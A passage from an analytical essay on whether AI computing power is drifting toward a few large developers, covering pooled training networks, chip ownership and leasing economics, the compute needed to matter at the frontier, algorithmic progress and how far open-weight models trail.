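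For a network like Covenant's, extending an 81-day run to 8.6 months would roughly triple the total FLOP, while the gap is about 1,000-fold. An 810-day run would perform ten times as many operations as the 81-day run, but by the formula its result would be worth about 40% less than that of an 81-day run started shortly before the deadline.

Owners who already have their chips gain nothing by waiting for better ones. If only algorithms are improving, the best length for a training run is about 11 months. A network can also add machines during a run, as most of the pooled runs did. Neither longer runs nor added machines narrow the gap with large developers much, and those developers can lengthen their runs too. Epoch AI found that frontier training times had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and projected that they would reach nine months around 2027.

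### Pooling between universities

Universities already share computing power on a larger scale than most volunteer networks. GovTech reports that the National Research Platform, which began in the United States in 2023, has brought together more than 1,400 chips and 50 colleges. A small central staff handles security and routine operations, so individual campuses don't need their own specialists.

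A team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the Morgridge Institute tested how well AI training fits such a system by training more than 30 versions of a model that predicts the properties of proteins (Ross, 2026, *The PATh to NAIRR*). After each epoch, or complete pass through the data, the software saved the model and sent it to any suitable chip that was free, often at another university. The work used 13 sites, nine types of chip and 19,695 chip-hours, or about 16 chip-hours per epoch.

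CHTC's *Breaking the GPU Bottleneck* (2026), a summary from the university's computing centre, reports no loss of quality. Ross adds that results varied more than on identical chips. Each model trained at only one site at a time, so the experiment avoided the synchronisation problem. This approach suits many independent jobs, such as comparing small models, running finished ones or teaching. It would not speed up a single frontier run. If every chip in the experiment had been as fast as an H100, a cluster the size of Colossus 2 would take less than a minute to do the same work.

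Reinforcement learning is a more promising use for scattered machines. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a system in which Apple computers produce attempts at tasks and a data centre chip updates the model. Producing the attempts often takes over 90% of the running time, so outside owners could supply most of the machines even though one operator runs the training.

### Pooling and premise 3

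A network would need about 18,000 participants with eight B200 chips each to match Grok 4 in the time Covenant-72B took, and more if quality loss grows with the number of groups. The hardware alone would cost about $8 billion, based on the $450,000 ChinaTalk gives for a popular eight-chip Nvidia server. Premise 3 is therefore correct for volunteers and small companies in 2026, and Epoch AI expects this to remain true for the rest of the decade. Covenant-72B suggests that the main obstacle is finding enough owners and paying them, since slow connections accounted for only a small share of its time.

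Medium-sized companies could complete a Grok 4-sized training run with ten 100 MW sites instead of relying on thousands of strangers, because each site has nearly 400 times the computing power that Covenant-72B used on average. No group of independent companies has tried this.

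## How dispersed computing power comes under the control of large operators

Ten companies with 100 MW each could in principle train a frontier model together, but if premise 4 is right, they will rent or sell their computing power to a large operator instead. Testing this requires separate counts of who owns the world's AI chips and who uses them.

### Ownership and use

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and Chinese companies together held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Everyone else held about 24%. Epoch AI considers neoclouds the most important group among these remaining owners, which also include government-backed projects, research laboratories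 and companies that buy chips for their own use.

The five largest owners raised their share by buying new chips faster than the other owners, which did not require small owners to sell theirs. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so the other owners more than doubled theirs even as their share fell from 37% to 29%.

The use of computing power is less concentrated than its ownership. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated in May that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used about 20–30% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers probably used less than half. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave a figure for each of the five. The shares below assume 16 million H100-equivalents were running, Epoch AI's estimate if chips begin operating three months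 after they are sold.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | Share of world total | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 4% | SpaceXAI |

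Together, the five account for 38%. If chips take six months to come into use, only about 12 million were running and the share rises to 51%, so their share is probably, but not certainly, less than half. The estimates for individual developers are also rough, and Google DeepMind's total could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

Ownership and use of chips differ mainly because cloud companies rent out their chips, including nearly all of those that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Google says about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as business users of Google's own models. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show. Much of the computing power that the five developers do not use probably goes to smaller model developers, to companies that run freely downloadable models, and to fields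 such as biology and robotics.

### When leasing pays

Suppose an owner can earn U per chip-hour by using its chips itself, or P by putting them in a pooled network. It may also place a value K on keeping control of them. If a large operator offers a rent of R, the owner does better by leasing when:

R > max(U, P) + K

All the earnings are averages that include idle hours. Running costs are about the same in each case, so the comparison leaves them out.

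For example, an owner with a 20 MW site and 24,000 H100-equivalents could lease them out for about $2.30 per H100-equivalent-hour, the rent implied by the estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues for 2026. If the owner could instead sell answers from an open model for $3 per busy hour, but its chips were busy only half the time, U would be $1.50. A pooled network might offer tokens worth $2, which the owner values at $1.60 because their price may fall before it can sell them. Leasing would then earn 70 cents more per hour than the next best choice, or about $147 million a year for the whole site. The owner would turn down the lease only if it valued independence at more than that, or if it found enough customers to keep its chips busy more than 77% of the time.

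Chip rents change faster than most owners' other options. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the price of a one-year H100 rental as about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 through 2024. Chip rents then rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

A leading developer can outbid most owners because its models earn more per chip. SemiAnalysis calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic could each earn over $100 billion a year per gigawatt by selling access to their models on recent Nvidia chips. Renting a large block of computing power that is available soon costs up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year. If an owner could earn only $20 billion from the same gigawatt, both the owner and the developer would gain from a lease at any rent between $20 billion and $100 billion.

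Whole-company accounts suggest a lower ceiling on what a developer can bid for computing. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure. That is $1.72 of revenue per dollar spent, down from about $2.07 in the second quarter. Anthropic attributes the fall partly to $5 billion of short-term computing, which costs significantly more than its long-term contracts. The spending includes chips used for training, which bring in no immediate revenue, but the figures show that a developer cannot keep raising its bids without reducing its margin.

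### The lease of Colossus 1

In May 2026, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, which had acquired xAI. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) gives the site's capacity as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. By June the deal also covered part of Colossus 2, bringing the total to about 325,000 chips, at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026). Bloomberg reports total payments of nearly $45 billion in *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

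Epoch AI counts Colossus 1 as about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If the other 105,000 chips are Nvidia GB200s, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, the rent is about $3 per H100-equivalent-hour. That is nearly four times the 81 cents it costs to provide that hour at a typical large site.

SpaceX also had unusually little use for the site. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a post in which Elon Musk said SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that delays and mismatched chips had made it hard to connect Colossus 1 to the company's other data centres. Both circumstances would lower U. Rent was probably not the only attraction, since analysts told Fortune (2026) that SpaceX wanted a prominent AI customer before it sold shares to the public.

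The arrangement grew quickly, and by October Anthropic had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which it expected in December. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX was by then making more than half its money from those rentals. Musk warned that renting out computing power might be more profitable than developing new AI, which is what the leasing inequality states.

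The Colossus 1 lease is strong evidence that even a company that trains frontier models can be tempted to lease out its computing power, but weaker evidence about what small owners would do, because Colossus 1 had belonged to one of the five best-resourced developers.

### Neoclouds and their tenants

Neoclouds own a lot of computing power, but a few large companies use much of it. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, has 850 MW of active capacity. Microsoft provided 62% of its revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's 2025 share prospectus. CoreWeave also rents to OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Microsoft rents out some of its neocloud capacity to its own customers, so one company can own a chip while a second resells time on it and a third decides what it runs.

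In many of these deals, the tenant gets control of the computing power before the site exists. Anthropic, for example, has committed to future capacity from the neoclouds Lambda and Nscale. If Lambda cannot secure the lease for its building, $34.9 billion of its deal lapses, and Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to find financing. Lenders want to see a large tenant before they lend, so a neocloud's chips may never be available to smaller customers.

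### Sales and mergers

An owner can also sell its chips, or the whole company. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the computing power it used. Its chips then belonged to SpaceX, which had other ways to make money from them and within months had rented out a whole site.

Neoclouds may consolidate next. In October 2026, Musk predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 of them, because lenders had almost stopped financing companies that depend on AI data centres. Musk is not a neutral observer, since SpaceX competes with neoclouds for tenants.

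Nvidia has a reason to resist such consolidation, since a few giant buyers would each have more power over its prices. Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* summarises Patel's view that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is financing neoclouds to keep many players in the market. If so, neoclouds survive partly because Nvidia supports them, which keeps more of them in business but makes them less independent.

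Large developers can get such companies' capacity without buying them. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes Anthropic Direct, under which partners secure land, power and buildings and then manage the data centres. Anthropic leases the computing power for five years, for a total of $125.2 billion, at dedicated sites that other companies own.

### Control of a pooled network

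In a pooled network, the coordinator can gain control of the computing power while the owners keep their chips. Covenant-72B's participants depended on Covenant AI for the rules and on Bittensor for their pay in TAO.

Sam Dare, Covenant AI's founder, blamed Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves when the company left the network in April 2026. A group called the "triumvirate" formally governed Bittensor, but Dare alleged that Steeves controlled it. Unchained reports that Dare also accused Steeves of making changes on his own, stopping the issue of new tokens to Covenant AI's networks and selling large amounts of TAO to pressure the company. In The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*, Dare says Steeves did this to regain control of a project that had grown too big to manage. Steeves denies the accusations. According to TodayOnChain's *Covenant AI Leaves Bittensor Amid Decentralization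 Concerns, TAO Drops 18%*, he says that he has no special privileges and that his sales were ordinary trades.

If Dare is right, one person could cut off the income of a network with more than 70 contributors without touching any of their chips. Even if Steeves is right, the contributors did not choose the validator's rules. But they were free to leave, and participants restarted the networks without Covenant AI. A restarted network still needs a source of payment, which is harder to copy than software.

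The dispute shows that a few people can hold most of the control over a network with many owners. It does not show computing power moving to the largest operators, because neither Covenant AI nor Bittensor trains frontier models.

### How fast the largest developers' share could grow

Epoch AI offers a simple illustration of where current growth could lead. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's computing power, and their total quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their share after t years is:

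share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The share doubles to 40% after 2.4 years and passes 80% after 4.8. It would pass 100% after 5.6 years, which is impossible, so the difference in growth rates has to disappear before then.

The result is very sensitive to that difference. If the two developers' computing power grew only 10% faster than the world's, their share would take 7.3 years to double. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, forecasts that the developers' power capacity will triple each year while the world's doubles, according to the newsletter The AI Corner. At those rates, a 20% share would pass 80% in 3.4 years. Patel expects the two companies to control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028.

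To gain control of most computing power, the leading laboratories would have to take most of the new chips. In Patel's August 2026 interview, the host put their share of newly added computing power at about a third. If that fraction stayed the same, their share of the total could approach a third but not exceed it.

Epoch AI calls its illustration naive. The growth rates come from only a year or two of data. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already close to $1 trillion a year, and once the leading developers used most of the world's computing power, that spending would have to more than double every year for their computing power to keep quadrupling. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

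The illustration also concerns use. Two developers could reach 80% by renting from thousands of owners, or from the same five hyperscalers as today.

### Factories and central power stations

American factories once faced a similar choice between generating their own electricity and buying it from a utility. According to the US Census Bureau's *Historical Statistics of the United States*, industrial companies generated about 58% of the country's electricity in 1902, 30% in 1920 and 21% in 1930, and utilities generated the rest. The utilities' large turbines used less coal per unit of electricity than a factory's small ones. Utilities could also keep their machines busy for more of the day, because factories, trams and homes needed power at different times.

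Yet the electricity that industrial companies generated themselves also rose over the same period, from about 3.5 billion to 23.5 billion kilowatt-hours. Utilities gained their share mainly by supplying new demand, much as the hyperscalers have gained theirs by buying new chips. Some factories had good reasons to keep generating their own electricity. A paper mill, for example, needs steam to dry its paper and can use the same steam to make electricity.

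The comparison supports the idea of a long-term drift towards large owners. But it exaggerates the pressure on today's owners of AI chips, because the efficiency gap between small and large generators was much wider than the roughly 10% cost gap between medium-sized and giant AI sites.

A factory that shut down its generator and bought electricity still decided how to use it, much like a company that now rents from a cloud company instead of running its own servers. An owner that leases its chips to Anthropic is the supplier rather than the customer, and Anthropic decides what the chips do. American states also came to regulate utilities' prices and require them to serve the public, while AI cloud companies are generally free to choose their customers and often compete with them.

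### What an owner keeps after leasing

An owner that leases its chips may keep the right to end the contract, refuse to renew it or raise the price. These rights restrain the tenant only if it would suffer from losing the chips. Suppose the tenant needs T months to replace them, the owner must give n months' notice, and the chips earn the tenant v a month after rent. If T is longer than n, the tenant's loss is roughly:

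loss = (T − n) × v

At the June rent of $1.25 billion a month and Anthropic's average revenue of $1.72 per dollar of computing, v (monthly revenue minus rent) is about $0.9 billion. If Anthropic had three months' notice but needed nine months to replace SpaceX's chips, it would go six months without them and lose about $5.4 billion. SpaceX might lose very little, since it told regulators that, because of the shortage, the capacity would "easily be redeployed to other customers". SpaceX could use that difference to demand a higher rent or attach conditions.

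In a post that Willison quotes, Musk claimed that SpaceX had the right to reclaim computing power depending on what a customer's AI does. The contracts allow either side to leave with 90 days' notice, but under the October terms neither side can give notice until January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other.

SpaceX's leverage also depends on how long the shortage lasts. Anthropic plans to replace short-term computing with long-term capacity, and its software can move work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which shortens T. But about $214 billion of its commitments depend on partners' financing, buildings or permits, or can be terminated, and Anthropic expects to pay only about $4 billion of that by September 2027. Losing SpaceX's chips would probably hurt Anthropic until more capacity arrives.

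SpaceX and its customers depend on each other. One customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. If rents fell, Anthropic could threaten to leave, and its departure would leave SpaceX with idle chips.

Longer contracts limit these threats. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* describes a ten-year plan that rests largely on contracts Anthropic cannot cancel. Such a contract secures the owner's income but usually prevents it from raising the rent or finding another tenant for years. The Information's *Nebius and CoreWeave Tout Short-Term Cloud Deals, While AWS Goes Long* suggests that cloud providers differ on how long contracts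 should be. Short contracts let Nebius and CoreWeave charge more when chips are scarce, but the companies risk losing tenants when chips are easier to get.

Large suppliers can have influence even without a right to cancel. Anthropic warns in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs". The three are also investors in Anthropic and customers for its models, so they have several ways to put pressure on it.

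A small owner has almost no leverage over a large tenant. The 20 MW site in the leasing example has about 2% as much computing power as Anthropic used at the end of 2025. If its owner ended the lease, Anthropic could move the work elsewhere. A large developer that leases from fifty small owners therefore depends less on its landlords than one that leases from a single large owner, unless the fifty agree to act together.

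### Whether the drift is inevitable

At the end of 2025, roughly half or more of the world's AI computing power served users other than the five best-resourced developers. Some of those users can outbid a frontier developer. The AI Corner mentions reports that the trading firm Jane Street makes more money per megawatt than Anthropic does, and such an owner has no reason to lease its computing power to a developer. Public supercomputers such as JUPITER are outside this market. Old chips in homes and universities may also stay where they are because moving them into a large operator's system costs more than they can earn.

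Premise 4 is right about the direction of the drift for commercial owners of modern chips, at least while computing power is scarce and leading developers earn more from it than most others do. The Colossus lease and the neoclouds' tenants show that control can shift quickly and without a sale. But the drift depends on prices, so it could slow or reverse if rents fell or more companies found profitable uses for their own chips. An owner that leases out its chips sometimes keeps some influence over them, but in 2026 the owners with enough capacity to restrain a frontier developer were themselves very large companies.

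## How much computing power it takes to matter at the frontier

Premise 5 is that the computing power that stays with small owners does not affect who holds frontier capability if it is well below the frontier. Testing this requires defining what it means to matter at the frontier and estimating how much computing power a frontier model takes. In December 2026, Anthropic revealed that the amount was lower than outsiders had generally assumed.

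### Four senses of relevance

An owner's computing power, or a group's, could be relevant to the frontier in four senses:

1. Matching: it is enough to train a model as good as the best one.
2. Following: it is enough to train a model as good as the best one of a fixed number of months ago, such as six.
3. Reaching a level: it is enough to train a model with a particular ability, such as finding security flaws in a web browser, however far the frontier has moved since.
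4. Being needed: a leading developer could not replace it without a serious loss.

Suppose a pooled network trains a model as good as the best one of 18 months ago. The network has reached every capability level that frontier models had reached by then, which matters a great deal if one of those abilities is dangerous or valuable. But it does not match the frontier or follow within six months, and no leading developer needs its chips. Colossus 1 is the opposite case, because Anthropic would suffer if it lost the site, even if the site's owner never trained another leading model.

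Matching the frontier or following it gets harder as the frontier advances, while reaching a fixed level of capability gets easier as methods improve. An owner of computing power can therefore fall further behind the frontier even as it becomes able to train models that were once beyond its reach.

### Kaplan's disclosure

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high, and that computing power remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

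Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any one run. The report also notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ FLOP as their threshold for frontier models, so a leading model could fall below it.

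"Most" allows for exceptions, so Anthropic's smaller models could be below 10²⁶ FLOP while the largest, Mythos and Fable, are above it. Vladimir Nesov makes this point on LessWrong in a reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. He thinks Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. For the sake of argument, he supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶, and he guesses that Anthropic's next, larger model will take 1.5 × 10²⁷.

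A model's training total can also understate the computing power behind it. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 learned partly from the outputs of the bigger Mythos 5. If so, Opus 4.8's total would leave out much of the computing that made it good.

### The gap at 10²⁶ FLOP

Covenant-72B, the largest pooled run so far, used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated its network's speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. At that speed, the network would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. The table compares both totals with four possible targets.

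| Target | FLOP | Multiple of Covenant-72B | Multiple of the network's 100-day capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Under 210 | Under 13 |
| Fable 5.0, as Nesov supposes | 3 × 10²⁶ | 630 | 39 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 | 64 |
| Anthropic's next large model, as Nesov guesses | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 3,100 | 190 |

The last column is probably too favourable to the network, whose real speed may have been less than a tenth of Epoch AI's figure. The comparison with Covenant-72B itself is more reliable. A 200-fold increase is within the 50- to 5,000-fold growth that Epoch AI considers possible for pooled runs. That increase would require about 3,500 participants with eight B200 chips each, compared with the 18,000 needed to match Grok 4.

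These multiples don't account for the quality lost by splitting a run among many groups. By Epoch AI's naive extrapolation, a run with 3,500 groups would need about five times as much computing power to make up for that loss. The multiples also leave out any advantage from Anthropic's unpublished methods. If those were a year ahead and methods improved sixfold a year, the computing power needed would rise another sixfold. With both corrections, the gap grows from about 200-fold to about 6,000-fold.

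The capability needed to matter at the frontier is also rising. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one scale, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the previous two. Anthropic already has better models than those it sells. 机器之心 reports that an internal model from November scored 186.3 on Anthropic's own version of the index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best released Claude model.

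Kaplan's figure changes more for medium-sized owners. An H100 running at 40% of its theoretical speed takes about 70 million hours to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would occupy a 100 MW site with 120,000 H100-equivalents for 24 days, or a 20 MW site for about four months. Renting the chips at $2.30 an hour each would cost $160 million. A 100 MW site is apparently big enough for the final run of many frontier models, although Phillips-Robins and colleagues described it as no longer big enough for frontier training.

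### Computing beyond the final run

A developer does not know in advance which design, data and settings will work, so it trains many smaller models to find out. It also abandons some large runs and uses existing models to write and filter training data. backslashN reports that, according to Anthropic, the 10²⁶ figure includes a model's own reinforcement learning stage. The trial runs needed to design that stage presumably use computing power beyond that figure.

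The stage after pre-training can add a lot of capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive Sonnet models had nearly the same loss after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. Scattered chips can do much of this later work, but it requires training environments, which consist of tasks for the model to attempt and programs to score the results. Anthropic runs thousands of these environments, according to 机器之心. An independent network would have to build or buy its own.

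Published accounts give some idea of how laboratories divide their computing power:

- Epoch AI collected spending figures for Anthropic in 2025. The company spent about $4.1 billion on training models, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion.
- In September 2026, Anthropic released Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that in the week of 13–20 July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power for research and development, and research led by AI took about 12%.
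- Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a standard form for such disclosures. Their example gives 64% to improving capabilities and 19% to serving customers, but the numbers are illustrative, not measured.

None of these totals separates final runs from experiments, but they allow a rough comparison. At $2.30 per H100-hour and 40% of theoretical speed, $4.1 billion would buy about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 26 runs of 10²⁶. Even if Anthropic trained ten models of that size in 2025, those runs would have used less than half of the money. At the end of that year it was using 1.19 million H100-equivalents, which could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in two and a half days.

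Developers also depend less on any one supplier if the final training run needs relatively few chips. A 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 H100-equivalents, and the world had some 16 million in operation at the end of 2025, so a developer that lost one supplier could find enough chips elsewhere. Large suppliers still have leverage because leading developers want hundreds of thousands of chips for research and for serving customers.

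*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes the total number of operations needed to develop an idea from the number of chips needed to test it. A better way to divide a model among chips may take few operations to develop, because testing it doesn't require training the model to the end, but the test still needs a large cluster. An owner with few chips could not run it, however long it waited.

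*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) is more encouraging for small owners. It classifies the transformer (the standard design of language models) and mixture-of-experts as advances that depend on large-scale computing. But it attributes a large part of past progress to ideas that also help at small scale, such as FlashAttention, which reduces the data a chip moves when it computes how words in a text relate to one another. The paper tested several such ideas on two sizes of a small model, so its results are weak evidence about which ones would still help at 10²⁶ FLOP.

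An owner that only wants to follow the frontier can skip most experiments by copying published methods, but a developer that wants to lead has no one to copy. The cost of experiments is therefore a much larger obstacle to matching the frontier than to following it or reaching a fixed level.

### Algorithmic progress in both directions

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines algorithmic progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or better data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's study of long training runs used a threefold annual fall. The table shows how this changes the compute needed for a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

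| Years from now | FLOP needed at threefold progress | FLOP needed at sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

A network that never grew beyond Covenant-72B's total could reach that level in about three years at the faster rate, or almost five at the slower one. Some estimates of the rate are much higher. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that the computing power needed to reach a fixed capability falls far faster than the usual figures suggest. But the paper accepts that its estimate is probably too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests and test questions leak into training data.

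The same progress also helps the leaders, who usually have it first. Suppose methods improve by a factor of a each year and everyone's training compute grows by a factor of c. A follower has 1/g of the leader's computing and learns of each improvement d years late. Its run is then worth g × aᵈ times less than the leader's, while the value of the leader's runs grows by a factor of a × c a year. The follower's lag in years is:

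lag = (log g + d × log a) ÷ (log a + log c)

Suppose improvements make computing 6 times as effective each year (a = 6) and both sides' computing grows 5-fold a year (c = 5). A follower with 1/200 of the leader's computing then trails by 19 months if it gets every improvement at once, and by 25 months if it gets them a year late. With 1/13 of the leader's computing, it trails by 9 or 15 months. The follower doesn't catch up in any of these cases, because both sides' computing grows at the same rate. After three years, the follower could train today's best model, but the leader's runs would use 27,000 times as much effective computing as today's.

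This calculation would change if 10²⁶ FLOP remained enough, as Kaplan has suggested it might. If the leader's runs stopped growing while a pooled network's grew fivefold a year, the network would close a 200-fold gap in run size in a little over three years. It would still trail the leader by however long the leader kept its methods secret.

Some algorithmic improvements also help small runs less than large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture-of-experts makes a 10²⁰ FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient and a 10²⁵ FLOP run four times as efficient. If many improvements follow this pattern, publishing them helps large owners more than small ones, and the formula understates the lag.

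### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide the best evidence of how closely less well-equipped developers can follow the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks their lag on several measures, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute of their lag in cyber abilities.

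| Measure | Published | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber abilities, UK institute | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber abilities, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The lag in months does not show how much better the best model is. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) reports that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a composite index in June, a score a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier. By June, Claude Fable 5 was at 60. Epoch AI found that the four-month lag on its index corresponds to 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

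All these figures compare released models. The 6.9-point difference between Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's internal November model is almost as large as that 8-point gap. Although the two indexes are not identical, open models could be nearly twice as far behind the best model in existence as the public comparisons show.

By the lag formula, a developer four months behind the leader has about a third of the leader's effective computing power. The developers of open models are companies with large clusters of their own, not volunteers, but Chinese companies together held just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Either their training runs are not much smaller than the leaders', which Kaplan's disclosure makes more plausible, or something else helps them keep up.

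*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests Moonshot selected, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of 18 H100 chips. Its users therefore need far less computing power than Moonshot did to develop it, but they depend on Moonshot to release the next version too.

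### What distillation contributes

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many problems, collects its answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model on the good ones. The weaker model learns from worked solutions instead of finding them by trial and error.

Training a model on another model's solutions takes little computing power. A million solutions of 10,000 tokens each make 10 billion tokens. Training a 72-billion-parameter model on them once takes about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of the total used to train Covenant-72B. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, the solutions would cost $100,000. A small owner could afford that, and its model might gain abilities that took the original developer many experiments to produce.

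Distillation cannot easily put a follower ahead, because the outputs have to come from a model that is already better. It also depends on access, which a leading developer can limit by watching for customers who collect answers in bulk, hiding its models' reasoning or keeping its best model to itself. Epoch AI lists distillation and talent among the ways Chinese and open-model companies might compete with the frontier, but the published lags do not show how much of these companies' progress comes from each. If distillation accounts for much of it, the lag would grow once leaders stopped selling their strongest models.

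### Whether a lag of months is short enough

If others can match the leader's current abilities within months, the leader has little time to exploit them alone. Defenders can prepare with nearly the same tools, and customers can switch if the leader abuses its position. Open models strengthen this argument because the developer cannot take them back once people have downloaded them. Several laboratories are also close together at the top. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models within about 0.2 units of one another on a scale where the frontier rises 0.55 units a year, a spread of four or five months.

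Models well behind the frontier can have serious effects too. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Attackers could do serious harm with such a model, but this would give them no influence over who trains the best model.

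The opposing view is that AI will speed up AI research so much that a short lag becomes a large difference in capability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that, with enough computing power, the current trend leads to a system that can design its own successor. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes an assessment that, by November, Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

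Suppose a leader is four months ahead of its rival and then doubles its research speed while the rival's stays the same. After a year, the leader has made 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace and the rival 12, so the gap has grown from 4 months to 16. If the leader's research becomes only 1.2 times as fast, the gap grows to 6.4 months.

*My picture of the present in AI* estimates a gain close to the lower figure. It estimates that engineering is 1.6 times faster but overall progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster, because engineering is only part of the work and experiments also need chips. The doubling at Anthropic is not directly comparable, since a company can also speed up by hiring people and buying more chips. Outsiders cannot easily determine the true gain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessment behind the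 news reports, states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The evidence from OpenAI is also mixed. Radar Digital cites a METR estimate that the company's pre-training loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Measured capability has not accelerated as much, and researchers disagree about why.

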